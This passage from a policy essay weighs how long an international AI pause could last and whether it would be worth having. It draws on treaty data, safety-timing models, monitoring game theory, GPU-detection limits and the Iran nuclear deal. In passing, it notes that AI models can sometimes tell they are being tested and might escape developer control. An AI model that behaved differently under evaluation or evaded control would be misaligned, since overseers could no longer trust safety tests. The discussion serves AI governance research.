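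A fight over adopting an agreement can also leave it with defenders. Nzelibe (2018), in *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, argues that treaties adopted without domestic conflict are more fragile because they lack an organized group that fought for them and will fight again to keep them. World trade rules faced fierce opposition from protectionists but proved resilient. Investment treaties passed through legislatures easily, and several countries later withdrew or demanded new terms after losing legal cases. These case comparisons cannot supply a hazard rate, but they suggest that an AI pause adopted almost unanimously after a disaster could have few committed defenders five years later, though owners of inference-only chips might be among them.

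Arms control is a closer comparison, but the sample is very small. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong 2021), a master's thesis, starts with 48 nuclear arms control agreements proposed since 1945, of which 29 entered into force. Most of those 29 lasted more than 24 years, and several of the exceptions were too recent to have done so.

This record looks better than it is, because Budlong counts an agreement as surviving if another one replaced it. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet strategic ballistic missiles for just five years, yet it counts as long-lived. Budlong also measures how long agreements stayed in force, not whether the parties obeyed them. Seventeen of the 29 had no means of verification, and those tended to last longer, perhaps partly because nobody could prove a violation. An AI pause could likewise stay formally in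 force while leakage removed most of its value.

### How often states leave

Treaty withdrawals are easier to count than treaty collapses. The dissertation *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* identifies more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019 and finds that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labor or environmental ones. An AI pause would be a security agreement with very large economic costs, so it is unclear which group it would resemble.

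Exits from agreements also peaked during global upheavals such as decolonization and the end of the Cold War. A constant hazard rate averages calm and turbulent decades together. If advanced AI itself upsets the balance of power, a pause would have to survive the kind of period in which states have been more likely to leave their agreements.

An agreement can survive one member's exit. The Oxford political scientist Inken von Borzyskowski studied withdrawals from 532 international organizations since 1909 and found that the organizations generally survived, although the departure of a founding member could hasten their end. When an economically powerful state left, the organization often reformed or the state came back. But an AI pause between the United States and China would probably not survive either country's departure, even if dozens of smaller members wanted to continue, so the exit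 rate of its two main members matters far more than the average across all members.

### From treaty records to an AI pause

The next table converts Nyarko's figures into yearly hazards by spreading them over 30 years. For comparison, it also includes the hazards implied by two judgments about AI. The AI Futures Project gives even odds that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, and antra thinks somebody would defect after three or four years.

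| Basis | Hazard per year | Chance of lasting ten years | Expected time in force of a ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US treaties, from Nyarko | 0.005 | 95% | 9.8 years |
| US executive agreements, from Nyarko | 0.017 | 84% | 9.2 years |
| AI Futures Project | 0.069 | 50% | 7.2 years |
| Antra, taking 3.5 years as the average | 0.29 | 6% | 3.3 years |

Even antra's pessimistic guess is well below the break-even hazard of 1.03. Someone who accepts that guess would need to expect heavy leakage, a severe surge or some other drawback of a longer pause to conclude that a one-year pause gains more time than a longer one.

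The treaty rates are probably too low for AI. Nyarko's sample includes agreements on double taxation and the return of stolen vehicles, which offer little reward for cheating, but a country that broke an AI pause might hope to gain a decisive military or economic advantage. AI may also become three times easier to build each year, which missiles do not, so AI inspectors might have to lower their thresholds faster than arms inspectors usually do.

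The rates could be too high for two reasons. Nyarko counts an agreement as ended when the State Department drops it from its list, which happens when agreements expire on schedule as well as when they break down. Two governments that both feared losing control of superintelligence might also have more reason to keep a pause than to keep most treaties.

Any rate based on agreements in force also leaves out agreements that never took effect. In Budlong's sample, 19 of the 48 arms control agreements never entered into force, so about 60 percent did. If an AI pause had the same chance of taking effect, the expected time in force of the ten-year example would fall from 3.17 years to 1.9. This estimate doesn't account for the possibility that governments would accept a one-year pause more readily than a ten-year one.

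## Whether a pause shorter than alignment needs is worth having

A pause that stays in force for three years may still fall far short of the time alignment needs. People who expect alignment to take decades can argue that a pause of a year or two has no value, because alignment would still be unsolved when it ended.

The objection to short pauses holds if everyone knows how long alignment will take and partial progress protects no one. Suppose alignment needs exactly 20 more years of work and dangerous AI is two years away. A one-year pause leaves researchers 17 years short, and a ten-year pause leaves them eight years short. Both postpone the catastrophe, but only an effective delay of at least 18 years prevents it. The objection therefore applies to most long pauses too. It also depends on how long alignment takes. If alignment needed exactly three years, a one-year pause would be enough,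 and pausing for nine more years would add nothing.

### When nobody knows how long alignment will take

Suppose instead that people can say only that alignment will take between six months and 50 years in total, and that they consider each doubling equally likely. The answer is then as likely to lie between one and two years as between 10 and 20. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. It suits someone who doesn't know even roughly how hard the problem is. The chance that t years will be enough is:

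chance of enough time = ln(t / 0.5) / ln(50 / 0.5)

If researchers have two years anyway, a pause changes their chances as follows:

| Extra time from the pause | Total time | Chance that it is enough | Gain from the last year added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 30% | – |
| 1 year | 3 years | 39% | 9 points |
| 2 years | 4 years | 45% | 6 points |
| 5 years | 7 years | 57% | 3 points |
| 10 years | 12 years | 69% | 2 points |

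The first extra year adds 9 percentage points, and the next nine add about 3 points each on average. A one-year pause is clearly worth having here, even though it will probably be too short. It is worth more when researchers have less time to begin with. An extra year would add 24 points if they had only six months, but 2 points if they already had ten years.

These diminishing returns also narrow the gap between the two pauses compared earlier, the one-year pause with a collapse hazard of 0.05 a year and the ten-year pause with a hazard of 0.30. The ten-year pause lasts more than three times as long on average, but it raises the chance of having enough time only about twice as much, by about 18 percentage points compared with 9. It would lose this advantage at a hazard of about 0.89 a year, below the 1.03 at which the two pauses would last equally long on average. Both calculations ignore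 leakage and catch-up surges.

Someone with firmer views about how long alignment will take would get different numbers. The forum post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, work whose steps must be done in order, so hiring more people does not speed it up. If every length in that range were equally likely and researchers had two years without a pause, a one-year pause would not improve their chance of finishing. A ten-year pause would give them a 10 percent chance. A person who is sure of this range has good reason to dismiss short pauses and to expect little from a ten-year one.

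### Risk that falls a little each year

Partial progress on alignment might make a catastrophe less likely, even if it doesn't rule one out. For example, researchers might learn to detect some kinds of deception but miss others.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who waits may get a more skillful surgeon but could die of the disease first. In his analysis, each year of delay likewise makes the launch safer, but people continue to die of illness and old age that superintelligence might have cured.

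Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would extend this to about 1,400. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching now would lengthen the average life unless the risk of killing everyone was above 97 percent. When waiting is possible, his model implies that another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than the yearly chance of dying from other causes, which he puts at 2.5 percent, multiplied by the chance that a launch now would succeed. Delay must therefore lower the risk by more than about 1.2 percentage points a year if the current risk of catastrophe is 50 percent, or about 2 points a year if it is 20 percent.

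Nothing in this rule requires the pause to last until alignment is solved. A year that reduces the risk from 50 to 45 percent is worth having even if the risk never falls below 10 percent. The table gives some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 80% |
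|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

Fast progress on safety favors a short wait because the risk soon becomes low. Very slow progress can also favor an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The longest waits are favored when the danger is great and safety improves slowly but steadily.

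Bostrom also expects progress on safety to speed up once researchers have the system they need to make safe. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid gains, about a year of fast ones, and then several slower years. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause once the system exists, for a few months to a few years. This supports a short pause taken late, but it assumes developers can stop before the system escapes their control.

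Some of the model's results are hard to accept. With no safety progress, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately even at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone, because the survivors would live so long in the other 5 percent of cases. Bostrom says he is examining one moral perspective, which gives no weight to people not yet born, and is not proposing a policy.

Carlsmith considers this a glaring moral omission. His threshold of 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year comes from a similar comparison that also includes the survival of civilization. Giving future generations more weight lowers the threshold. He also thinks Bostrom's 2.5 percent yearly death rate is too high.

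Whether a short pause is worth having can depend on what is valued. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent and a year of work removes one-hundredth of it, or half a percentage point. Under Bostrom's assumptions, that reduction is too small to justify waiting, so he would launch at once. If only the survival of civilization counts, Carlsmith's threshold for a year's delay is about 0.1 points, so the same year would be worth waiting for.

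Carlsmith also uses this reasoning against some pause supporters, who would stop AI over a risk of 1 percent or less without asking how quickly delay would lower it. At that level, a pause could remove at most one percentage point of risk, however long it lasted. Other dangers to civilization may not stay constant during a pause. If existing AI makes biological weapons easier to produce, each year of delay carries more risk.

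### One model of how fast safety research works

The value of a year's pause thus depends largely on how quickly research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, centers his model on this unknown rate in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that builds up over time and protects every later model. He divides the danger into two parts, one from each month that a dangerous model is in use and one from each step to a stronger model. Knowledge reduces both in the same proportion:

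monthly hazard = hazard without any safety knowledge × exp(−S)

S is the amount of knowledge. The hazard halves each time S increases by about 0.69. How much a month of research adds to S depends on how productive safety research is.

To get numbers, Gan takes several judgments from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost every mental task in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rival could catch up if the leader fell more than about 12 months behind, which leaves 30 months in all. Gan then works out whether developers could keep the monthly hazard below a fixed ceiling in that time:

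1. Without safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times to get it below the ceiling.
3. If developers devoted all their computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months.
4. The whole task would therefore take at least 17.2 months.

Giving safety research more computing power speeds it up less than one might expect. In Gan's scenario, 20 times the usual share makes it only about 2.7 times as fast.

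The 17.2 months fit within the 30 available. But the 2.9 months are a guess, and the minimum time is inversely proportional to how productive the research turns out to be:

| Productivity, compared with Gan's central value | Minimum time to meet the ceiling | Within 30 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 8.6 months | Yes |
| The same | 17.2 months | Yes |
| 57% | 30 months | Only just |
| Half | 34 months | No |
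| A quarter | 69 months | No |

Below 57 percent of the central value, no schedule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Above 57 percent, success is not certain, because developers cannot spend all their computing power on safety and also build the final model. The plan that Gan shows to work needs at least 69 percent, so whether any plan works between 57 and 69 percent is an open question. A year of delay may therefore be more than enough or have no chance of working, depending on a quantity that governments would not know when they chose the length.

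In Gan's model, a 12-month pause greatly reduces risk even though it is too short to meet the ceiling. The pause comes at the start of the 18-month period. Developers shift their research computing to safety while it lasts, then return to their usual safety effort. Meeting the ceiling would take 17.2 months of such work, but 12 months reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent. In the harder case mentioned earlier, where early safety knowledge fades and the pause would have to last 35.5 months, an immediate 12-month pause still reduces the risk to 30 percent.

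Delay can also do harm. If safety research produces nothing, holding capability research to a small constant share of computing power leaves dangerous models in use for longer at each stage. In one of Gan's examples, a rule that stretches the 18 months to 30 then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points. (The effect of a full stop depends partly on how fast developers move after they restart.)

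All these figures come from one economist's illustrative calibration, and Gan calls its inputs judgments, not estimates. He set the productivity of safety research so that 12 extra months would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, to match the AI Futures Project's opinion of what a cap on risk could achieve. The large benefit of a year is therefore partly assumed, so it isn't independent evidence that a year would help. The model is more useful for showing how much depends on the productivity of the research. It also shows that staying within a hazard limit isn't the same as being safe, since a hazard exactly at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

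### A year or two, or many years

People who want to slow AI disagree about how much time alignment needs. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, if developers used it for alignment, "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Lifland replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small will take many years. His group does not think researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work.

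Part of the gap comes from different goals. Suppose the risk starts at 40 percent and halves every year. One year brings it down to 20 percent, a large reduction, but getting it down to 2 percent takes more than four years. The log-uniform example is similar. The first extra year is the most valuable, but a 95 percent chance that alignment has had enough time requires about 40 years in total.

The two sides also seem to disagree about how close alignment is. Lifland points out that Amodei, in his November essay, says the risks could become "very small" with the right choices and hardly mentions international coordination. A slowdown in the United States alone could last no longer than the country's lead over China. If Amodei expects such a slowdown to make the risk very small, he must think alignment is much closer than Lifland does.

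Neither Amodei nor Lifland has measured how long alignment will take. Amodei's evidence is that researchers can learn far more from today's models, which is a good reason to value a year of research more now than in 2023. But it is little help in estimating how many such years alignment needs, and Gan likewise objects that a regulator cannot rely on it for a number. Lifland can point out that researchers have no method they trust for aligning superintelligence. This justifies doubting that one year is enough, but it does not show whether alignment needs five years or thirty.

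His group's own figures also suggest that it sees considerable value in a limited delay. It expects a cap on risk that would let the leading country stay ahead of its rival to lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. A 40 percent chance is still appalling, so welcoming the cap is consistent with calling it far too weak.

Much of the dispute is about who will do the research. Carlsmith thinks human researchers are so few and slow that a hard alignment problem would take them a very long time. Safe AIs doing the research could work faster and in far greater numbers, and might shorten even research that must be done in sequence, except for experiments that can't be sped up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not expect present-day humans to solve alignment at all, and would use a halt to make people more intelligent first. Carlsmith expects that to take more than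 a decade, since biologists would have to develop the methods and the enhanced people would then have to do the research.

He accepts that someone who is highly confident that only a ban lasting several decades can save humanity should concentrate on getting one, but he sees no good basis for that confidence. If there is a fair chance that AI can do useful alignment research safely, a few years could matter a great deal, and people should keep working on alignment while they campaign for more time.

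### When a short pause gives false reassurance

These calculations assume that people know how much danger remains when the pause ends. A short pause could mislead them. Companies would have stopped, run their tests and published reports, and a government might take this as proof that the problem was under control. In the log-uniform example, there is still a 61 percent chance after a one-year pause that alignment needs more time.

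Bostrom warns that calls for a pause may lead to "safety theater", in which companies complete forms and procedures that don't reduce the real risks and take effort away from work that might. He also worries that if a pause comes too early and seems to have achieved nothing, people may refuse to pause later, when researchers could learn more from the time.

Better tests would help, but a system can pass them and still be dangerous. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20 percent risk therefore has an 80 percent chance of passing its first test, and one with a 10 percent risk has a 90 percent chance. Such tests catch terrible systems fairly quickly but hardly distinguish a dangerous system from one twice as dangerous. Real tests may be even less informative, since models can sometimes tell that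 they are being tested.

A short pause could do more harm than good if it falsely reassures governments. Suppose they might otherwise have agreed to a ten-year halt that held, but a successful one-year pause convinces them that they no longer need it. In the log-uniform example, the one-year pause adds 9 percentage points to the chance of having enough time, and the ten-year halt would have added 39. The short pause does net harm if the long halt had more than about a 23 percent chance of happening, but it is still well worth having if that chance was only 5 percent.

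Governments could reduce this danger by using test results to decide when the pause ends. Bostrom finds that this policy does better than a fixed date because it allows an early launch when systems keep passing and a longer wait when they keep failing. It works only if the people in charge are willing to extend the pause after a bad result.

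## Secret work and the shrinking time to respond

A government that extends a pause needs to know it could still detect a rival's cheating in time to respond. This gets harder as chips and methods improve, even if everyone has obeyed the pause so far, because a country that starts cheating in the third year has less work to do than one that starts in the first.

Li Gan models this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026. Two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to a 36-month pause. Gan asks at each date whether both would still rather comply than cheat.

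### How long the follower needs to catch up

The follower starts six months behind. At first, about 81 percent of its progress comes from picking up the leader's discoveries, which Gan calls diffusion, and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to pick up as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to close the gap.

During the pause neither country's AI improves, so the gap stays the same. But Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples each year. In his model, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so a secret program that starts a year later could work twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating after one year catches up in 8.6 months, while one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7 months.

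The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to restart its own program once it learns of the cheating. In Gan's main example, the leader can restart at once, and inspectors who take ten months to find a secret program would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

In the model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so a pause that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep the window from shrinking. Plan A, which lets the stock grow during its five-year stop, would have to make up for the lost time another way.

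### How much monitoring a pause needs, and what it may cost

Gan gives each country a score for every outcome. If both comply, each scores 2.5. If one country's secret breakout succeeds, it scores 3.2 and the rival that kept waiting scores 0.6. If both race, each scores 1.0. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, both countries race, so the cheater scores 1.0 instead of 3.2.

Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret program, and w the response window in months. Then:

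chance of catching a cheater in time = 1 − exp(−mw)

Cheating stops paying once this chance reaches 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the score for complying. The monitoring needed for that is:

minimum m = 0.383 / w

With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.032, which means inspectors would have to find a secret program within 31 months on average. If the window halves, the minimum m doubles.

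The countries' payoffs also limit m. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 points per unit of m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 points more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. The two limits are equal when the window is 6.9 months long, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (m) | Score after paying for it |
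|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating. But paying them would leave each country with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing, so both would refuse.

### What moves the date

The result depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how alike the two countries are:

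| Change to Gan's main example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |
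| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |

Cooperation does not fail at month 31.8, because only 4.2 months of the pause remain. The follower needs at least that long to catch up, so the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed.

The same reasoning favors shorter pauses, because a cheater gains only if the pause outlasts the breakout. In the main example, monitoring becomes too expensive at month 18.9, when a breakout takes 6.9 months. If the scores stayed the same, a pause due to end before about month 26 would therefore never reach a point where cheating was both worthwhile and too expensive to deter. Extending it past then would bring the problem back. A longer announced length can in this way raise the hazard of collapse, an effect the simple survival model leaves out.

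Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge normally grows half as fast as the leader's. If the agreement required both countries to do the same safety research and inspectors verified it, catastrophe would be about a third less likely with a 36-month pause. Cooperation would then score 2.6 instead of 2.5. Cheating would be less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.4 months would be long enough.

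A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement between the two possible. China is probably closer to Gan's main example in compute, if Fithian is right that the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

Better security can also lengthen the window. If the leader's discoveries spread half as fast, the follower's initial catch-up time rises from 12 to 14.9 months. Plan A's research transparency would probably shorten the window.

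### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes his dates as conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He says no evidence guides his choice of how much each country values survival and control. The follower's lag and catch-up time are again judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If growing compute shortens that window too, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

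The risk of racing also makes a large difference. The scores assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but Gan's own simulation puts it at 80 percent. At 80 percent, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the leader's threat to restart becomes believable after about six months. Cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

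Even when an agreement can hold, the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* has a second equilibrium in which both countries race because each expects the other to. The paper therefore shows when a pause could last, but not whether governments would choose one. It also assumes a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in a stag hunt monitoring would only have to reassure each side that the other will cooperate.

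Deterrence is also a weak standard, since monitoring that meets it catches only 32 percent of breakouts in time and the rest succeed. That is tolerable only if the threat of discovery keeps anyone from trying, so a government that feared a reckless rival could not rely on deterrence. Catching 90 percent within a 12-month window would take six times as much monitoring, and each country would lose about 5.2 points, more than three times what cooperation is worth.

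A successful breakout might also matter less than Gan's scores indicate, because he treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In his simulation, a leader overtaken during the pause restarts on schedule and still reaches the final capability level first, at month 39.6. Cheating would then benefit a country only if it could use its temporary lead before the race ended.

The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more reliable than the dates. In every version Gan tests where the countries have any time to respond at the start, they have less after two years.

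### How well inspectors could find a secret project

In Gan's model, governments buy whatever rate of detection they want. There is more public research on how large a site must be for inspectors to find it than on how quickly they would find it. The most detailed estimate is in *How to Catch a GPU*, which draws on data from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

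The threshold of about 10,000 H100-equivalents mentioned earlier applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Inspectors looking for smaller sites would also have many more to check, because the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

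Deliberate concealment makes detection less certain. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it considers the largest sites hard to hide. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* gives a more confident assessment, arguing that inspectors working inside companies and data centers could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also estimates that governments could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Both claims are strongest for sites that inspectors already know about, so they are compatible with the more pessimistic estimates for hidden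 sites.

If a census found 98.5 percent of today's 20.2 million chips, as Plan A expects, it would miss about 300,000. That could be enough for a large training run if one government controlled most of them, although a site of that size would also be among the easiest to find. *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, calls the plan's modeling of secret projects a current best guess.

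Inspectors also need to find a secret training run before it finishes. *The Closing Window* estimates that a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its weights are easy to copy, so even a government that deleted them might not be able to convince its rivals that no copies remained.

### How quickly training gets easier

Most of the earlier examples assumed that the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a fall of about 2.7-fold a year, with a margin of error from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

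Other estimates vary at least as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The choice makes an enormous difference to how long a pause stays enforceable. Take the earlier example of a dangerous model that would need a million H100s today, with inspectors who can reliably find sites of 10,000 or more:

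| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

If inspectors learned to find sites a tenth as large, they would gain only about two more years at the threefold rate and 15 months at the sixfold rate. Chips are improving too. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year. Combined with a threefold gain from better methods, this would cut the cost of training a given model by a factor of 4.5 a year.

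Methods might improve more slowly during a pause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from using more compute, because some inventions help large training runs far more than small ones. Extrapolating from its experiments, the paper estimates that two such inventions, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, could explain most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. If this is right, a cap on training runs would slow this kind of progress, and a small secret project would gain less from it than the historical rates suggest.

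Measurements of individual models leave it uncertain how fast capability rises at a fixed training budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the yearly rise, and its highest estimate was 16 times its lowest. AI systems that do research could also push the rate above anything in the historical data.

*The Closing Window* therefore concludes that a pause of more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. It classes progress in methods as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers everywhere forget a discovery. By contrast, it classes a state's refusal to accept inspections as reversible, because a later government may accept them.

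### The Iran deal and its one-year margin

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was designed around response time. Its negotiators used a measure called breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough nuclear material for one bomb. *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* describes the measure as a creation of the negotiations.

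The deal aimed to raise breakout time from two or three months to more than 12, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. Iran had to cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium from about 10,200 to 5,060. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, below the 90 percent needed for a weapon, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, about a quarter of what it would have to enrich further to make one bomb. Iran also had to store its spare centrifuges under seals that would alert inspectors to tampering.

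Because the deal limited both Iran's equipment and its stockpile, the planned breakout time would have stayed above 12 months for 13 years. In Gan's example, the response window falls below seven months in less than two years. An AI pause would need a similar limit on compute to keep its window from shrinking, and better methods could still shorten it.

The Arms Control Association thought Iran was more likely to attempt "sneakout", or cheating at a secret site, than to cheat at a declared one. But Iran would have had to rebuild its whole supply chain in secret, starting with uranium ore, and inspectors were to monitor its mines for 25 years and its centrifuge production for 20. Inspectors monitoring an AI pause would start from a weaker position, because millions of chips are already in use and a cheater would not have to make new ones.

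The deal's limits also had end dates. Iran could start enriching uranium with more advanced centrifuges after ten years, and the caps on enrichment and stockpiles expired after 15. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated that breakout time would fall to three weeks within 16 years. In 2017 Rex Tillerson, the US secretary of state, complained that "one can almost set the countdown clock" to the return of Iran's nuclear program, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Nuclear Deal 'Sunset' Gets Scrutiny*.

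The deal broke down long before any of those dates. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, less than three years after the signing, and restored sanctions. Inspectors had not caught Iran rushing to build a bomb, and Chin and Lincy judged in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (2017) that it was largely keeping to the main nuclear limits, though pressing against some of them. Iran began openly reversing its commitments in May 2019, after the remaining members failed to make up for the sanctions. By September 2020 its breakout time had fallen to roughly four months, according to *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020), a report from the advocacy group JINSA.

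An agreement is technically durable as long as its members can detect cheating and respond in time, and politically durable as long as they want to keep it. The Iran deal's designers planned for at least 13 years of technical durability, but its political support in Washington lasted less than three years.

The hazards from politics and from secret breakouts add up to the total hazard. Suppose politics contributes 0.25 of the 0.30 yearly hazard in the earlier ten-year example, and secret breakouts contribute 0.05. This split is invented. Perfect inspections would remove the 0.05 and raise the expected time in force from 3.2 years to 3.7. Halving the political hazard instead would raise the expected time to 4.7 years. Inspections would matter more if breakouts made up most of the hazard.

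Technical weaknesses can also undermine political support. The Iran deal's expiry dates gave opponents an argument against it years before those dates would have affected breakout time. In Gan's model, too, a pause ends when governments decide that cooperation isn't worth the cost of monitoring, even though inspectors could still carry it out.

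## Loss of public concern and the pull of forgone benefits

A pause can lose political support even if every party obeys it. When the disaster people feared does not happen, they worry less. Some decide it was never likely, though the pause may have prevented it. Meanwhile, the benefits given up become easier to see. Patients want the drugs that better models might have found, investors want profits, and governments want growth, while nobody can identify the people whom the pause saved.

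### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and down with ecology* (1972) that the American public rarely pays close attention to one domestic problem for long, even if the problem remains unsolved. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle. A blog post, *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), reproduces his account of its five stages:

1. Some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public is not.
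2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that the government can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually learn how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject and others get bored. A newer problem draws their attention.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programs created to deal with it usually survive.

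Governments that adopted an AI pause after a serious incident would be acting in the second stage, and the third would soon follow. Downs thought a problem was most likely to fade from public attention if few people suffered from it, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it wasn't exciting. A successful pause makes the danger from advanced AI fit this description, because systems that haven't been built don't harm anyone. The blog post adds that in Gallup's surveys of the country's most important problems, only the economy worries most people year after year. This is a problem for a pause, since many of its costs are economic.

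Downs relied on impressions, not data. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested his idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization. Most policy areas had one clear peak decade of activity. In the five areas where they could compare the years on either side of the peak, activity was 66 percent higher afterward. Because their count includes mergers and closures, it shows that governments stay involved in a problem, but not that they keep strict rules.

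Public support for a policy can also outlast public attention to it. According to Resources for the Future's *environment an enduring concern*, pollution largely disappeared from Americans' lists of the biggest problems, but support for environmental protection lasted. Public indifference might therefore do a pause little harm if nobody powerful wanted to end it, but it would matter much more if AI companies were lobbying hard for a restart.

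### How quickly concern fades

The best-measured case of fading public concern is the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. *Influence of climate change and accidents on perception differs among energy technologies* (L'Her, Duncan et al., 2025) used software to classify more than 26 million tweets about energy as positive or negative. After most accidents, sentiment recovered half of its drop in less than three days. After Fukushima, sentiment toward nuclear power took 11.3 months to recover by half and more than three years to recover fully. At that half-life, about 11 percent of the drop would remain after three years. The tweets were all in English, so they are weak evidence of opinion in Japan.

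Concern faded more slowly in Japan. *The Effects of the Passage of Time from the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake* (Nakayachi and Nagaya, 2016) compared national surveys that asked people to rate their anxiety, with 5 the highest score. The average for nuclear accidents was 3.34 in 2008, 4.10 ten months after the earthquake and 3.64 in early 2015. About three-fifths of the increase had disappeared in three years. If the increase shrank by the same proportion each year, half of it was gone in a little over two years.

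Some concern can persist much longer among the people closest to a disaster. In a survey of people affected by the accident, 48 percent in 2012 thought radiation was likely to damage their health later in life. According to *Long-Term, Community-based Approach for Affected People Having Problems With Mental Health*, this share fell for four years and then leveled off, and nearly a third still thought so in 2019. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) finds a similar curve in visits to Wikipedia pages about major events, which drop quickly at first and then more slowly, with a small rise around the first anniversary.

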